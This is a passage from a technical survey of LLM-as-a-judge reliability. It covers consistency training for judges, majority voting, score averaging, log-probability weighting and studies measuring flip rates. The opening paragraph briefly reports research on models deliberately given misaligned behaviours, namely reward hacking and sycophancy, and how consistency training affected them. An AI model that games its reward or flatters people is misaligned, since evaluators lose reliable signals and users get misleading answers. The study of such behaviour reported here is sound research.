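Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, later applied seven consistency-training methods to 108 models that they had deliberately given bad behaviours. The training generally reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how people score it, but increased sycophancy. This gives some reason for caution about the hypothesis, but the evidence is only indirect because these were general-purpose models, not judges.

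### Training a judge on its own agreement

Judge-Consistency training, or ConsJudge, applies self-feedback to the judge model itself. Liu, Li and colleagues (*Judge as A Judge*, 2025) developed it for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model looks up documents and uses them to write an answer. They had found that judges of RAG answers were very sensitive to the wording of the evaluation prompt.

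ConsJudge uses that sensitivity to create training data. The judge evaluates the same material several times, each time with a prompt that asks it to consider a different combination of dimensions, such as completeness and hallucination. ConsJudge then measures how well each judgment agrees with the others, and uses one that agrees well as the "chosen" example, $y_c$, and one that agrees poorly as the "rejected" example, $y_r$. If three prompts lead the judge to one answer and a fourth leads it to another, the training pushes the judge towards the first answer.

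The push comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard way to train a model on pairs of better and worse outputs. For a prompt $x$, DPO minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_c \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_r \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability under the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the probability under the original model, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the training holds the model near its starting point. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero. The loss falls as the chosen judgment becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. In the terms of the framework, agreement between judgments is the signal from SelfEvaluate, and DPO is the SelfUpdate step.

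Liu and colleagues used the trained judge to supply the training signal for RAG models and reported that its judgments were more accurate for this purpose across several models and datasets. Its judgments also agreed with those of GLM-4-plus, a stronger model, more often than the baselines' did.

Both results are encouraging, but neither measures repeat-run agreement, so they don't show how much less often the trained judge contradicts itself. Agreement with GLM-4-plus is also weaker evidence than agreement with people, because two LLM judges can share a bias. Some disagreement between dimensions is legitimate. If the most complete answer contains an invented fact, a prompt about completeness and a prompt about hallucination should favour different answers. Training on agreement treats the outvoted judgment as the worse one even when it is right.

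*Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a general version of consistency training, in which a function $\phi$ scores how well a model's outputs on related inputs fit together. (The paper calls this property "self-consistency", although it is not the voting method.) For a pairwise judge, the related inputs could be the same two responses in both orders. $\phi$ could then be 0 if the judge favours the same response both times, or calls a tie both times, and −1 otherwise. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B changed its verdict on 18.9% of swapped MT-Bench pairs, so it would average −0.189.

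An attraction of this approach is that it needs no answer key: a verdict that changes with the order is a contradiction whichever response is better. But a judge could reach a perfect 0 by calling every pair a tie. Pres and colleagues warn about degenerate solutions of this kind, and recommend training for consistency together with an ordinary objective:

$$\max_\theta \; \big[\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}[\phi]\big]$$

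Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\mathcal{L}$ rewards good outputs, such as verdicts that match human ones, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to consistency. The judge that always calls a tie would score poorly on $\mathcal{L}$.

In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) combined the two kinds of training. They first trained a judge on example judgments with explicit criteria, then used DPO to make it less sensitive to order, length and formatting. Finally, they used reinforcement learning that rewarded the judge more when its pointwise scores and pairwise comparisons of the same material were compatible.

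The version with 8 billion parameters was consistent between the two formats in 65.5% of cases, up from 60.6% for the model it started from, but it was still inconsistent in about a third. Its accuracy, measured by agreement with human verdicts on the PandaLM test set, also rose from 69.6% to 76.8%.

Yang and colleagues also trained versions that skipped one stage, to see what each stage contributed. Without the consistency stage, agreement on PandaLM was 74.5%, 2.3 points lower than with it, and the losses on two other test sets were 2.0 and 2.7 points. Most of the accuracy gain on PandaLM therefore remained without the consistency reward. The comparison covers only accuracy, so it is unknown how much of the 4.9-point gain in consistency came from that reward. The consistency test items also came from the same source and process as the training data, so the gain could be smaller on unfamiliar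 material.

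## How can several verdicts from one judge be combined?

Retraining a judge requires example judgments, computing power and access to the model's parameters. A team without these can still run the judge several times on the same item and combine the verdicts. With some models, one call is enough, because the software can read the probability of every possible verdict, not just the verdict the model outputs.

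### From sampled answers to sampled verdicts

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the self-consistency method for problems with a short final answer, such as school maths. The usual practice was to have a model write out its reasoning while always taking the most probable next token, which produces one line of reasoning and one answer. Self-consistency replaces this with four steps:

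1. Prompt the model to reason in writing before it answers.
2. Sample several outputs from the same prompt, with random decoding switched on. Wang, Wei and colleagues drew 40, at temperatures of 0.5 to 0.7.
3. Extract the final answer from each output and discard the reasoning.
4. Return the most common answer.

If $a_i$ is the answer in sample $i$ of $k$, the result is

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}[a_i = a]$$

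where $\mathbb{1}[a_i = a]$ is 1 if sample $i$ gives answer $a$ and 0 otherwise.

One test problem describes a 60-mile bike trip with a first stop after 20 miles and a second stop 15 miles before the end, and asks how far apart the stops are. Without sampling, Google's PaLM 540B subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. One sampled output subtracted both distances from 60, and another worked out that the second stop was at mile 45. Both got the correct answer, 25.

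On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, voting over 40 samples raised PaLM's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%. Wang, Wei and colleagues suggest starting with 5 or 10 samples, which gave most of the benefit. These findings are about answering questions, not judging.

To apply self-consistency to judging, the software has the judge explain itself and give a verdict $k$ times on the same item, then discards the explanations and combines the verdicts. In *Themis*, Hu, Lin and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write a short analysis of a text and then rate it, ten times per text at temperature 1. They kept the most common rating and recorded the share of runs that gave it, which is one minus the flip rate. They favoured texts with a high share when they chose training data for a smaller judge.

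The method loses one advantage when it moves from maths to judging. Wrong answers to a maths problem can vary, so the right answer will usually win the vote even if the model gives it only 40% of the time, as long as no single wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time. A pairwise judge that can't call ties has only one possible wrong verdict, so the right verdict needs more than half the votes.

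Giving more weight to outputs the model considers more probable showed no clear benefit over an unweighted vote when Wang, Wei and colleagues tested it on GSM8K. Weighting each answer by the raw probability of its full text reduced accuracy to 59.9%. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a long explanation gets a far smaller weight than a short one, however good it is. Correcting for length brought accuracy back to 74.1%, almost the same as with an unweighted vote, because the corrected weights were nearly equal.

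### The arithmetic of five votes

Suppose there are two possible verdicts and each run gives the right one with probability $p$, independently of the others. The majority of five runs is right if three, four or five of them are right:

$$P = 10p^3(1-p)^2 + 5p^4(1-p) + p^5$$

The 10 and the 5 count the ways to choose which runs are right. For $p = 0.8$, the three terms are 0.205, 0.410 and 0.328, so the majority is right with probability 0.942.

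Two single runs disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, here 0.32. Two runs of the whole five-vote procedure produce different majorities with probability $2P(1-P)$, which is 2 × 0.942 × 0.058 = 0.109.

| Chance that one run is right | Chance that a majority of five is right | Disagreement between two single runs | Disagreement between two majorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.999 | 0.095 | 0.002 |
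| 0.80 | 0.942 | 0.320 | 0.109 |
| 0.55 | 0.593 | 0.495 | 0.483 |
| 0.30 | 0.163 | 0.420 | 0.273 |

If a single run has a 0.3 chance of being correct, voting makes the judge more consistent but less accurate. If the chance is 0.55, voting costs five times as much as a single run and changes almost nothing, so close calls remain unstable unless a team pays for a very large number of runs.

The probability $p$ applies to a single item, and a judge's average accuracy is a poor substitute for it. Suppose a judge is right with probability 0.8 on 70% of items and 0.3 on the other 30%. A single run is right 65% of the time, and two runs disagree 35% of the time. Using 0.65 in the formula gives an accuracy of 76.5% for five votes, but the true figure is 70.8% because voting lowers accuracy on the second group. Two five-vote verdicts disagree only 15.8% of the time. With unlimited votes, disagreement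 would disappear and accuracy would fall to 70%, since the judge would always be right on the first group and always wrong on the second.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. That is reasonable for repeated runs of one prompt with random decoding, but not at temperature 0.

### Majority, median or mean

Scores can be combined by taking the most common value, the median or the mean. Suppose five runs score a response 4, 4, 7, 8 and 9. The most common score is 4, the median is 7 and the mean is 6.4. The most common score looks odd here because it ignores how close the scores are to each other. Three of the five runs gave the response a high score, but no two of those scores were the same, so the result is the 4 that the other two runs happened to share.

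The median works well when a judge occasionally gives a badly wrong score. If four runs give 8 and a fifth gives 1 because the judge misread the response, the median is still 8, but the mean drops to 6.6. The mean is more useful for ranking because it preserves small differences. Scores of 7, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 7, 7, 7, 7, 8 both have a median and mode of 7, but their means are 7.4 and 7.2. For labels coded as 0 and 1, the mean is the share of votes for 1.

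An even number of votes can end in a draw. With two possible verdicts and a coin toss to settle draws, four votes are exactly as accurate as three (89.6% when $p$ is 0.8). An odd number prevents draws only if the judge can't call a tie. If it can, five runs might give two votes for A, two for B and one tie. Calling that item a tie seems reasonable, but two votes for A, two ties and one vote for B is less clear. If A counts as 1, a tie as 0 and B as −1, the median of those votes is 0, a tie, but the mean is 0.2, slightly in favor of A.

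Ties are a further problem because how often a judge declares them depends on the prompt. In *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash three slightly different prompts for comparing pairs of translations that human raters had called equal. Ties made up 12.4%, 21.3% and 37.6% of the votes. A majority vote counts a tie the same whichever prompt produced it, and counts a 5–4 result the same as a 9–0 result.

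They propose a rule that learns from a small set of comparisons with known labels how much a judge's ties are worth. Let $c_A$, $c_B$ and $c_T$ be the numbers of votes for A, for B and for a tie, out of $n$. Two quantities summarise them:

$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{c_A + 1}{c_B + 1} \qquad\qquad t = \ln\frac{c_T + 1}{n + 1}$$

The first measures how far A leads B, and the second rises with the number of ties. The three possible outcomes then get probabilities proportional to

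$$A: e^{\beta s} \qquad\quad B: e^{-\beta s} \qquad\quad \text{tie}: e^{\eta_0 + \gamma t}$$

where $\beta$, $\eta_0$ and $\gamma$ come from the labelled set. Dadkhahi and colleagues choose the verdict with the smallest expected error, counting a reversed preference as twice as bad as a mistaken tie. That amounts to picking a response if its probability is above one half and calling a tie otherwise.

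Suppose 20 runs give 8 votes for A, 3 for B and 9 ties. A majority vote returns a tie. If the fitted values were $\beta = 2$ and $\eta_0 = \gamma = 0$, the weights would be 2.25 for A, 0.44 for B and 1 for a tie. A's probability would be 2.25/3.69, or 61%, and the verdict would be A.

With 12 votes from Gemini 2.5 Flash, this rule had a lower average error than a majority vote on all eight tasks. The gap was large for judging factuality (0.451 against 0.647) and small for Chinese-to-English translation (0.497 against 0.527). Going from 4 to 12 votes increased the majority vote's error on six of the eight tasks. The new rule can't be used without labelled examples to learn from, though, and having them gave it an advantage over the majority vote, which had none.

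Some outputs contain no usable verdict. The judge may run out of tokens, refuse, or write that both responses are strong when the prompt asked for a letter. The software can also pick up the wrong part of a valid output. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), a study of judges that assess images as well as text, gives the example of digits in the explanation, as in "Step 2" or "5 charts". Its software therefore looks first for a digit after "Score:", and then for one shortly after the word "score" or "rating". A manual check of 300 outputs found no errors.

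When a run fails, a team can rerun the judge, drop the run or fill in a default score. Dropping runs is safe only if failures are unrelated to the response's quality. If a judge tends to run out of tokens while listing the faults of a bad response, the runs that finish will be the lenient ones. A default score can also distort the mean. If three of five runs give a response 5 out of 5 and the software fills in the middle score of 3 for the two that failed, the mean falls from 5 to 4.2.

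### Reading the probabilities in one call

When a judge gives a score without explaining it, all the randomness comes from sampling one token. Sampling a thousand scores would only estimate probabilities the model has already computed. Some companies' APIs return these probabilities, usually as logarithms called log-probabilities or logprobs. Together, the probabilities of all the possible verdicts form the judgment distribution.

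Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, used this distribution to get finer scores. They had noticed that judges often gave most texts the same score, such as 3 on a five-point scale, and returned whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals. Many texts therefore tied. In G-Eval, the prompt contains the task, the criteria and a list of evaluation steps that the model wrote beforehand, and the judge fills in only a score. The final score is the average of the possible scores $s_i$, weighted by their probabilities:

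$$\text{score} = \sum_{i} p(s_i)\, s_i$$

*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) used GPT-4o to rate how harmful models' responses were on a scale from 0 to 100. In its example, if the judge assigns 60% probability to a score of 30 and 40% to a score of 40, the weighted score is 34.

GPT-4's token probabilities were not available in 2023, so Liu, Iter and colleagues sampled 20 scores at temperature 1 and used each score's share of the samples as its probability. This estimate is rough, because a score with a true probability of 3% will be missing from 20 samples more than half the time. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) still ran a G-Eval judge 20 times at temperature 1.

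The weighting helped GPT-3.5 much more than GPT-4. On SummEval's news summaries, it raised the average Spearman rank correlation with human ratings from 0.346 to 0.401 for GPT-3.5, but only from 0.502 to 0.514 for GPT-4. GPT-4's average Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, was higher without the weighting (0.446 against 0.418). Liu, Iter and colleagues attribute this to the many ties among whole-number scores, which they argue inflate tau. None of these figures measures agreement between repeated runs of the same judge.

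Reading the probabilities correctly takes some care, because one verdict can correspond to several tokens. A judge asked for a yes or no might write "YES", "Yes" or "yes", so *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that express each verdict and then rescales:

$$p(\text{yes}) = \frac{\text{total probability of "yes" tokens}}{\text{total probability of "yes" and "no" tokens}}$$

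The rescaling also matters for numerical scores. If the judge puts 10% of its probability on words that aren't scores, and the rest on scores that average 80, the weighted sum is 72 without rescaling and 80 with it.

Score probabilities are harder to read from token probabilities on longer scales. On a scale from 1 to 10, some models write "10" as two tokens, so the probability of the token "1" combines the worst score with the best. Model providers also tend to return only the 20 most probable tokens, which is enough for a five-point scale but can cut off part of the distribution on a scale from 0 to 100. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* assigned a nominal probability of 0.00001 to any rating outside the top 20.

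### What the judgment distribution adds

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, systematically tested whether a judge's distribution over verdicts gives better verdicts than its text alone. They compared the distribution's mean with its mode, the most probable verdict, which a judge returns at temperature 0. Both come from the same distribution, so any difference in their accuracy comes from how one reads the judge's output, not from a better model or more runs. The tests covered pointwise scoring, pairwise comparison and prompts that show the judge a whole list of responses.

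The mean did better than the mode in 92 of 120 cases. Many of these cases share a judge or a set of items, so they aren't independent, but the pattern is fairly strong. Some of the largest gains came with pointwise scoring without reasoning on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. The judge scores each response separately and is right if the better one gets the higher score. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 84.0% with the mode to 88.0% with the mean, and Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 72.2% to 79.3%, so each judge made about a quarter fewer errors.

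Ties account for part of the gain. Suppose a judge gives one response a 55% chance of a 7 and a 45% chance of an 8, and gives another a 55% chance of a 7 and a 45% chance of a 6. Both have a mode of 7, so they tie if the judge outputs only its most likely score, but their means are 7.45 and 6.55. Suppose also that modes tie on 16% of pairs, each tie earns half credit, and the mean breaks three quarters of those ties correctly. Using the mean then adds 0.16 × (0.75 − 0.5), or 4 percentage points. These figures are invented, but they show that tie-breaking alone could produce a gain as large as GPT-4o's.

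The study measured accuracy, but the mean is probably also more consistent than the mode. If two adjacent scores have probabilities of 50.1% and 49.9%, a rounding difference on the server can reverse them. The mode then changes by a whole point, while the mean changes by about 0.002. In this sense, reading the distribution is like taking a vote with unlimited runs, and it can't correct a systematic error either. *TrustJudge* also uses probability weighting, but to address contradictions between scores and comparisons.

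Wang, Zhang and Choi also tried rules that penalise uncertainty, which often improved on other ways of reading the distribution. Their risk-averse mean subtracts a measure of how far the scores fall below the average:

$$\mu - \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\mu - X,\, 0)^2\big]}$$

Here $X$ is a score drawn from the distribution and $\mu$ is its mean. Suppose one response is certain to get a 7, and another has an 80% chance of an 8 and a 20% chance of a 3. Both have a mean of 7. The second response's penalty is $\sqrt{0.2 \times 4^2}$, or about 1.8, so its risk-averse mean is 5.2 and the first response ranks higher. The penalty makes sense if a small probability on a low score reflects a serious flaw that the judge has partly detected, but not if the low score is only noise.

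Probabilities are less dependable for pairwise comparison. *Who can we trust?* (2026) used LLM judges to compare SummEval summaries in pairs and turned the results into rankings with the Bradley–Terry model. This model gives each summary a strength $\theta$ and assumes that summary $i$ beats summary $j$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i} + e^{\theta_j}}$$

One can fit the strengths to the judge's probabilities or only to which summary won each comparison. If a judge's probabilities are consistent across pairs, both methods should give the same ranking. But excluding one outlying judge, using only the winners often matched or beat using the probabilities, in several cases by a wide margin. The researchers conclude that probabilities help when a judge's inconsistency is low or moderate, and that using only the winners is safer when it is severe.

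In *Distributional LLM-as-a-Judge*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train the judge so that the probabilities it gives to different verdicts match the distribution of human ratings. This treats disagreement among people as information the judge should reproduce, but it requires several human ratings per item.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Asking a judge to explain itself first changes what its probabilities mean. Let $r$ be one possible explanation and $v$ a verdict. Over many runs, the judge gives $v$ with probability

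$$p(v) = \sum_r p(r)\, p(v \mid r)$$

One run gives only $p(v \mid r)$, the probability of verdict $v$ given the reasoning $r$ from that run. Dadkhahi and colleagues found that once a judge has finished reasoning, nearly all the probability falls on one verdict, so they counted votes and ignored the probabilities.

Wang, Zhang and Choi likewise found that reasoning narrows the judgment distribution and often makes verdicts less accurate. If an explanation ends by calling a response good but slightly incomplete, the judge may put 98% of its probability on 7. The mean is then almost the same as the mode, and two responses that both get a 7 are nearly tied again. Without the explanation, the judge might have spread its probability over 6, 7 and 8 in a way that separated the two responses. A judge that reasons first may also fail to give a verdict the software can read, in which case Wang, Zhang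 and Choi fill in a default.

Reasoning can still make judges more accurate. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested three small Qwen 3 models, which can answer with or without a "thinking" stage, on pairwise comparisons from RewardBench. Thinking improved accuracy by about 10 percentage points. The table shows the results for the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters.

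| RewardBench category | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1% | 96.1% |
| Chat Hard | 60.1% | 78.8% |
| Safety | 84.2% | 87.7% |
| Reasoning | 77.1% | 96.1% |

The gains were largest for Reasoning (maths and code) and Chat Hard, where the differences between responses are subtle. In these categories a judge can work out things it couldn't see at once, such as whether a calculation is correct. On safety, a detailed rubric without thinking did even better, at 95.3%. Thinking took 1.5 to 2.5 times as much computation as an immediate verdict. Combining several immediate verdicts took three times as much and added at most 1.6 points in any category.

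The two studies are compatible. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B explain their verdicts when prompted to, while Qwen 3 was trained specifically to reason. Jayarao and colleagues also looked only at the verdicts in the text, so their judges without thinking didn't benefit from taking the mean. Neither study compared a reasoning judge with the full judgment distribution of the same model without reasoning, which would be a fair test. Until someone does, it seems sensible to let a judge reason when the task involves checking something, and to use the distribution when the task is to grade quality on a scale.

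### Which models still show their probabilities

Many of the strongest models no longer let users request token probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, these requests work only when the user sets the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't have the "none" setting.

Google has also moved away from offering log-probabilities. In July 2025, Dong (2025) announced them as a new feature for developers in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*. A developer reports in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that log-probabilities worked on preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro and then abruptly stopped working. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a bug and was told that Gemini 3 models intentionally no longer return log-probabilities.

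| Model | Can users read token probabilities? |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off |
| Gemini 3 models | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes, for the 20 most probable tokens |
| Open-weight models run on one's own hardware | Yes |

A model that supports the feature may still not return the numbers in some configurations. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer describes getting an empty list whenever the request also required a fixed data format. Teams often have judges answer in such a format to prevent unparseable verdicts, so they may have to choose between the format and the numbers.

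Open-weight models are the most dependable option for getting token probabilities, and some of them reason. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) uses the top 20 token probabilities from Qwen3, GPT-OSS and Gemma 4 models answering maths and science questions. If a judge reasons before giving its verdict, though, one still has to sample several explanations and average the verdict probabilities.

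With a model such as GPT-6 Astra, sampling is the only way to estimate the judgment distribution, much as it was for G-Eval with GPT-4. OpenAI accepts a temperature setting only when reasoning is off, so with reasoning on, the samples vary only as much as the default allows. Halving the standard error of the estimate takes four times as many runs.

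## How much inconsistency does repeated sampling remove?

Taking a majority vote over several runs makes an LLM judge much more consistent when it already clearly favors one verdict, but helps little with close calls. Most contradictions come from close calls, so the overall effect is modest. For the judge with the most detailed published data, a vote over five runs would remove roughly 38% of the disagreement between reruns, and a vote over nine would remove about half.

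### Fifty trials per question

That data comes from Yagubyan, who had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare 29 pairs of responses, 50 times per pair, at temperature 1. GPT-4o-mini had written one response in each pair and GPT-4o the other. Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality. When scored separately, the two sets of responses averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Judges would probably be more consistent on a typical benchmark, where many pairs have an obvious winner.

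The average flip rate was 13.6%, but the flips were concentrated in a minority of questions. The median was 4% for GPT-4o-mini and 6% for GPT-4.1-mini, while each judge exceeded 20% on 8 of the 29 questions. The highest flip rate was 56%, on a reasoning question where GPT-4.1-mini's most common verdict, a tie, appeared in just 44% of trials. Both judges were consistent on knowledge and roleplay questions. On ethics questions, GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict, while GPT-4.1-mini had a flip rate of 27%. Most categories had only two or three questions, so such differences could be due to chance.

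To see how many votes a stable verdict takes, Yagubyan repeatedly drew $K$ of the 50 trials at random and checked how often their majority matched the majority of all 50. One trial matched 86.6% of the time. Three trials reached 90%, eleven reached 95% and twenty about 97%. These are averages over all the questions. On the 15 questions with an average flip rate of at least 10%, it took 15 trials to reach 90%, and even 50 were not enough for 95%. (The paper's abstract mentions the 15 trials right after the 95% target, which makes the unstable questions look easier to settle than they were.)

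The published flip rates also let us estimate how often a whole vote would change if repeated. The table below gives these estimates for GPT-4o-mini, calculated by applying the binomial formula to each of the 29 questions and treating each as a choice between the most common verdict and one alternative.

| Votes per question | Result matches the judge's most common verdict | Two repetitions of the vote disagree |
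|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7% | 17.9% |
| 3 | 90.2% | 13.2% |
| 5 | 91.8% | 11.1% |
| 9 | 93.4% | 8.9% |

With nine votes, five questions account for about 84% of the remaining disagreement. Their flip rates are between 36% and 46%, so on these questions the judge has almost no preference that voting could reveal.

For GPT-4o-mini, using temperature 0 made verdicts more repeatable than voting at temperature 1 would, and it costs less. The average flip rate over ten runs at temperature 0 was 2.8%, whereas even nine votes at temperature 1 would miss the model's most common verdict 6.6% of the time. But the verdict a judge repeats at temperature 0 may not be the one it would give most often at temperature 1. When two verdicts are almost equally likely, temperature 0 may just make the judge repeat one of them.

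All these figures measure agreement with the judge's own long-run verdict, not with the truth. Yagubyan describes a single-run benchmark of 100 questions as containing about 14 "incorrect" outcomes, but the study has no answer key, so "incorrect" only means different from the majority. The majority verdict is also unstable on the closest questions. If a judge truly favours one response 54% of the time, a second set of 50 trials would produce the same majority only about two thirds of the time.

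Yagubyan also randomised the order of the responses from trial to trial, so the flips mix order effects with sampling noise. Under this design, a judge that always picked the first response would have a flip rate near 50% even with no sampling noise. The two effects are hard to separate because the paper uses the label A both for the response shown first and for the one GPT-4o-mini wrote. The question that still had a 50% flip rate at temperature 0 fits a pure order effect, but the two responses could also have been close in quality.

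### Averaging scores

Yagubyan's judges also scored every response 50 times by itself on a scale from 1 to 10. About 45% of the variance in these scores came from rerunning the judge on the same response, and the other 55% from differences between questions. Averaging five scores would cut the noise to 14% of the variance:

$$\frac{0.447/5}{0.553 + 0.447/5} \approx 0.14$$

That is enough to tell a good response from a poor one, but not to tell which of two good ones is better. Scores for the same response had a standard deviation of about 0.6, while the two responses in a pair differed by an average of 0.19 points with one judge and 0.36 with the other. Measuring the gap between two responses to within 0.3 points, with 95% confidence, would take about 31 scores per response.

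*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, by Ryan Lail and Luke Markham, reports much larger gains. They used 1,753 items from RewardBench 2, each with one question and four responses, only one of them correct. The judge scored each response from 1 to 10 after a short explanation, at temperature 1 and with its reasoning mode off. A judge got an item right only if the correct response had the highest average score, with no tie for first place.

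| Judge | One score | Mean of 2 | Mean of 3 | Mean of 5 | Mean of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.7% | 77.3% | 78.4% | 80.1% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.8% | 73.0% | 74.8% | 77.1% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.3% | 60.8% | 65.4% | 69.6% | 71.4% |

Three scores gave over two thirds of the improvement for every model, and the weaker models gained more. Eight scores cost only five times as much as one because Lail and Markham requested them in a single call, and OpenAI charges for the prompt only once. Eight scores from the mini model cost 20% more than one from GPT-5.4 and were 7.5 points more accurate. Eight from nano cost 40% as much as one from GPT-5.4 and were about as accurate.

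The second score supplied more than half of GPT-5.4's gain, probably because two whole-number scores can average to a half, which breaks ties. In a two-way vote with draws settled by a coin toss, a second vote would add nothing. Lail and Markham report how often GPT-5.4's scores tied, and subtracting the ties and the correct items from 100% gives the share on which it preferred a wrong response outright. The table also includes their second technique, which adds a one-sentence criterion to the prompt, such as an instruction to check that the steps in a maths answer are valid.

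| GPT-5.4 | Right | Tied | Wrong outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score | 71.7% | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| One score, with criterion | 74.7% | 17.4% | 7.9% |
| Mean of eight | 81.5% | 4.5% | 14.0% |
| Mean of eight, with criterion | 83.6% | 3.2% | 13.2% |

Averaging eight scores reduced GPT-5.4's ties by 15.9 percentage points. Correct verdicts rose by 9.8 points, but the model also preferred a wrong response 6.1 points more often. If a tie earned half credit instead of counting as wrong, as it would on average if a coin toss settled a tie between the right response and one other, accuracy would rise only from 81.9% to 83.8%. With one-third credit, for a three-way tie that includes the right response, it would rise from 78.5% to 83.0%. So roughly 2 to 5 points of the 9.8-point gain reflect better judgment than guessing among the tied responses, and the rest comes from counting ties as wrong.

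Breaking ties is still useful when picking one of four responses, and averaging broke them better than chance. But a finer scale or the judge's token probabilities might provide much of the same benefit in one call. The study doesn't report tie rates for the smaller models, so their larger gains could also come from breaking ties.

Claude Haiku 4.5 achieved the headline accuracy of 85.8% when it was given the criteria and its eight scores were averaged, at 1.3 times the cost of one GPT-5.4 score. Lail and Markham describe this as 13.5 points above the baseline, but that baseline is a single score from a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without Haiku's own single-score accuracy, one can't tell how much the averaging contributed. Both authors work for Composo AI, which sells evaluation tools, though the techniques they recommend are free to use and their code is public.

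### Voting on yes-or-no checks

Ties between scores can't inflate the gains when the judge answers yes or no and the number of votes is odd. Peng, Qi and colleagues (*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, 2026) had judges decide whether an AI agent's output met one specific requirement, such as reading a file before editing it. The outputs were research reports averaging 7,100 tokens and records of coding sessions averaging 49,400. Humans had labelled every item.

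For the voting test, each of six judges ran nine times at temperature 1 on a fifth of the benchmark. On the research reports, voting changed balanced accuracy by between −0.2 and +1.2 points relative to a single run, for every number of votes tested. Voting usually had a larger effect on the coding sessions. The table below lists these changes.

| Judge | 3 votes | 5 votes | 9 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
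| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +3.3 | +4.3 | +4.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +2.3 | +3.0 | +2.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +1.7 | +2.0 | +2.9 |
| GLM-5.1 | +1.1 | +1.6 | +2.8 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.6 | −0.1 | −3.6 |

A judge reading a very long record may miss the relevant step in one run and notice it in the next. Voting can fix this kind of mistake. Most of the benefit came from the first three to five votes.

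GPT-OSS-120B got worse because voting made its usual mistakes even more frequent. On 19.8% of the coding items, most of its nine runs were wrong. A single run got these items right 10.5% of the time, a vote of three 6.5% and a vote of seven 2.4%. (A vote of all nine got none right, because the group was defined as the items most of those runs got wrong.) The size of the drop is less certain. The test included roughly 170 coding items, and if they had the same proportions as the full benchmark, the correct answer was "no" on only about 30. Balanced accuracy gives those 30 as much weight as all the others combined, so a few changed verdicts could move the score by 3.6 points.

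Gains of a few points or less are typical elsewhere too. Taking the majority of three samples improved Haldar and Hockenmaier's judges by 1.4 to 3 points over a run without sampling, and voting had almost no effect in LifeSearch. In *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026), a judge decided whether speech transcripts preserved the original meaning. Three rounds of voting raised its correlation with human ratings from 0.854 to 0.863, and five or seven rounds did no better overall. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested four models on decisions about legal documents, a different task from grading model outputs. Voting over three identical calls changed accuracy by −0.40 to +0.41 points.

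### Why voting often gains so little

Five votes raise a judge's accuracy from 80% to 94% only if it has the same chance of being right on every item. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) allows for differences between items by drawing each item's chance of a correct verdict, $q$, from a beta distribution:

$$q \sim \text{Beta}\big(ps,\ (1-p)s\big)$$

Here $p$ is the judge's average accuracy, and a smaller $s$ means that the judge's chance of being right is close to 0 or 1 on more items. With $p = 0.8$ and $s = 1$, a majority of five is right only 82.1% of the time. In the study, such predictions came within 2 percentage points of the actual accuracy of majority votes.

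A judge's verdicts also vary for reasons that rerunning one prompt can't reach. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, gave four judges the same 50 pairs with six wordings of the prompt, in both orders, four times each. They split the chance that two verdicts disagree into four parts:

$$U_{\text{total}} = U_{\text{wording}} + U_{\text{order}} + U_{\text{interaction}} + U_{\text{call}}$$

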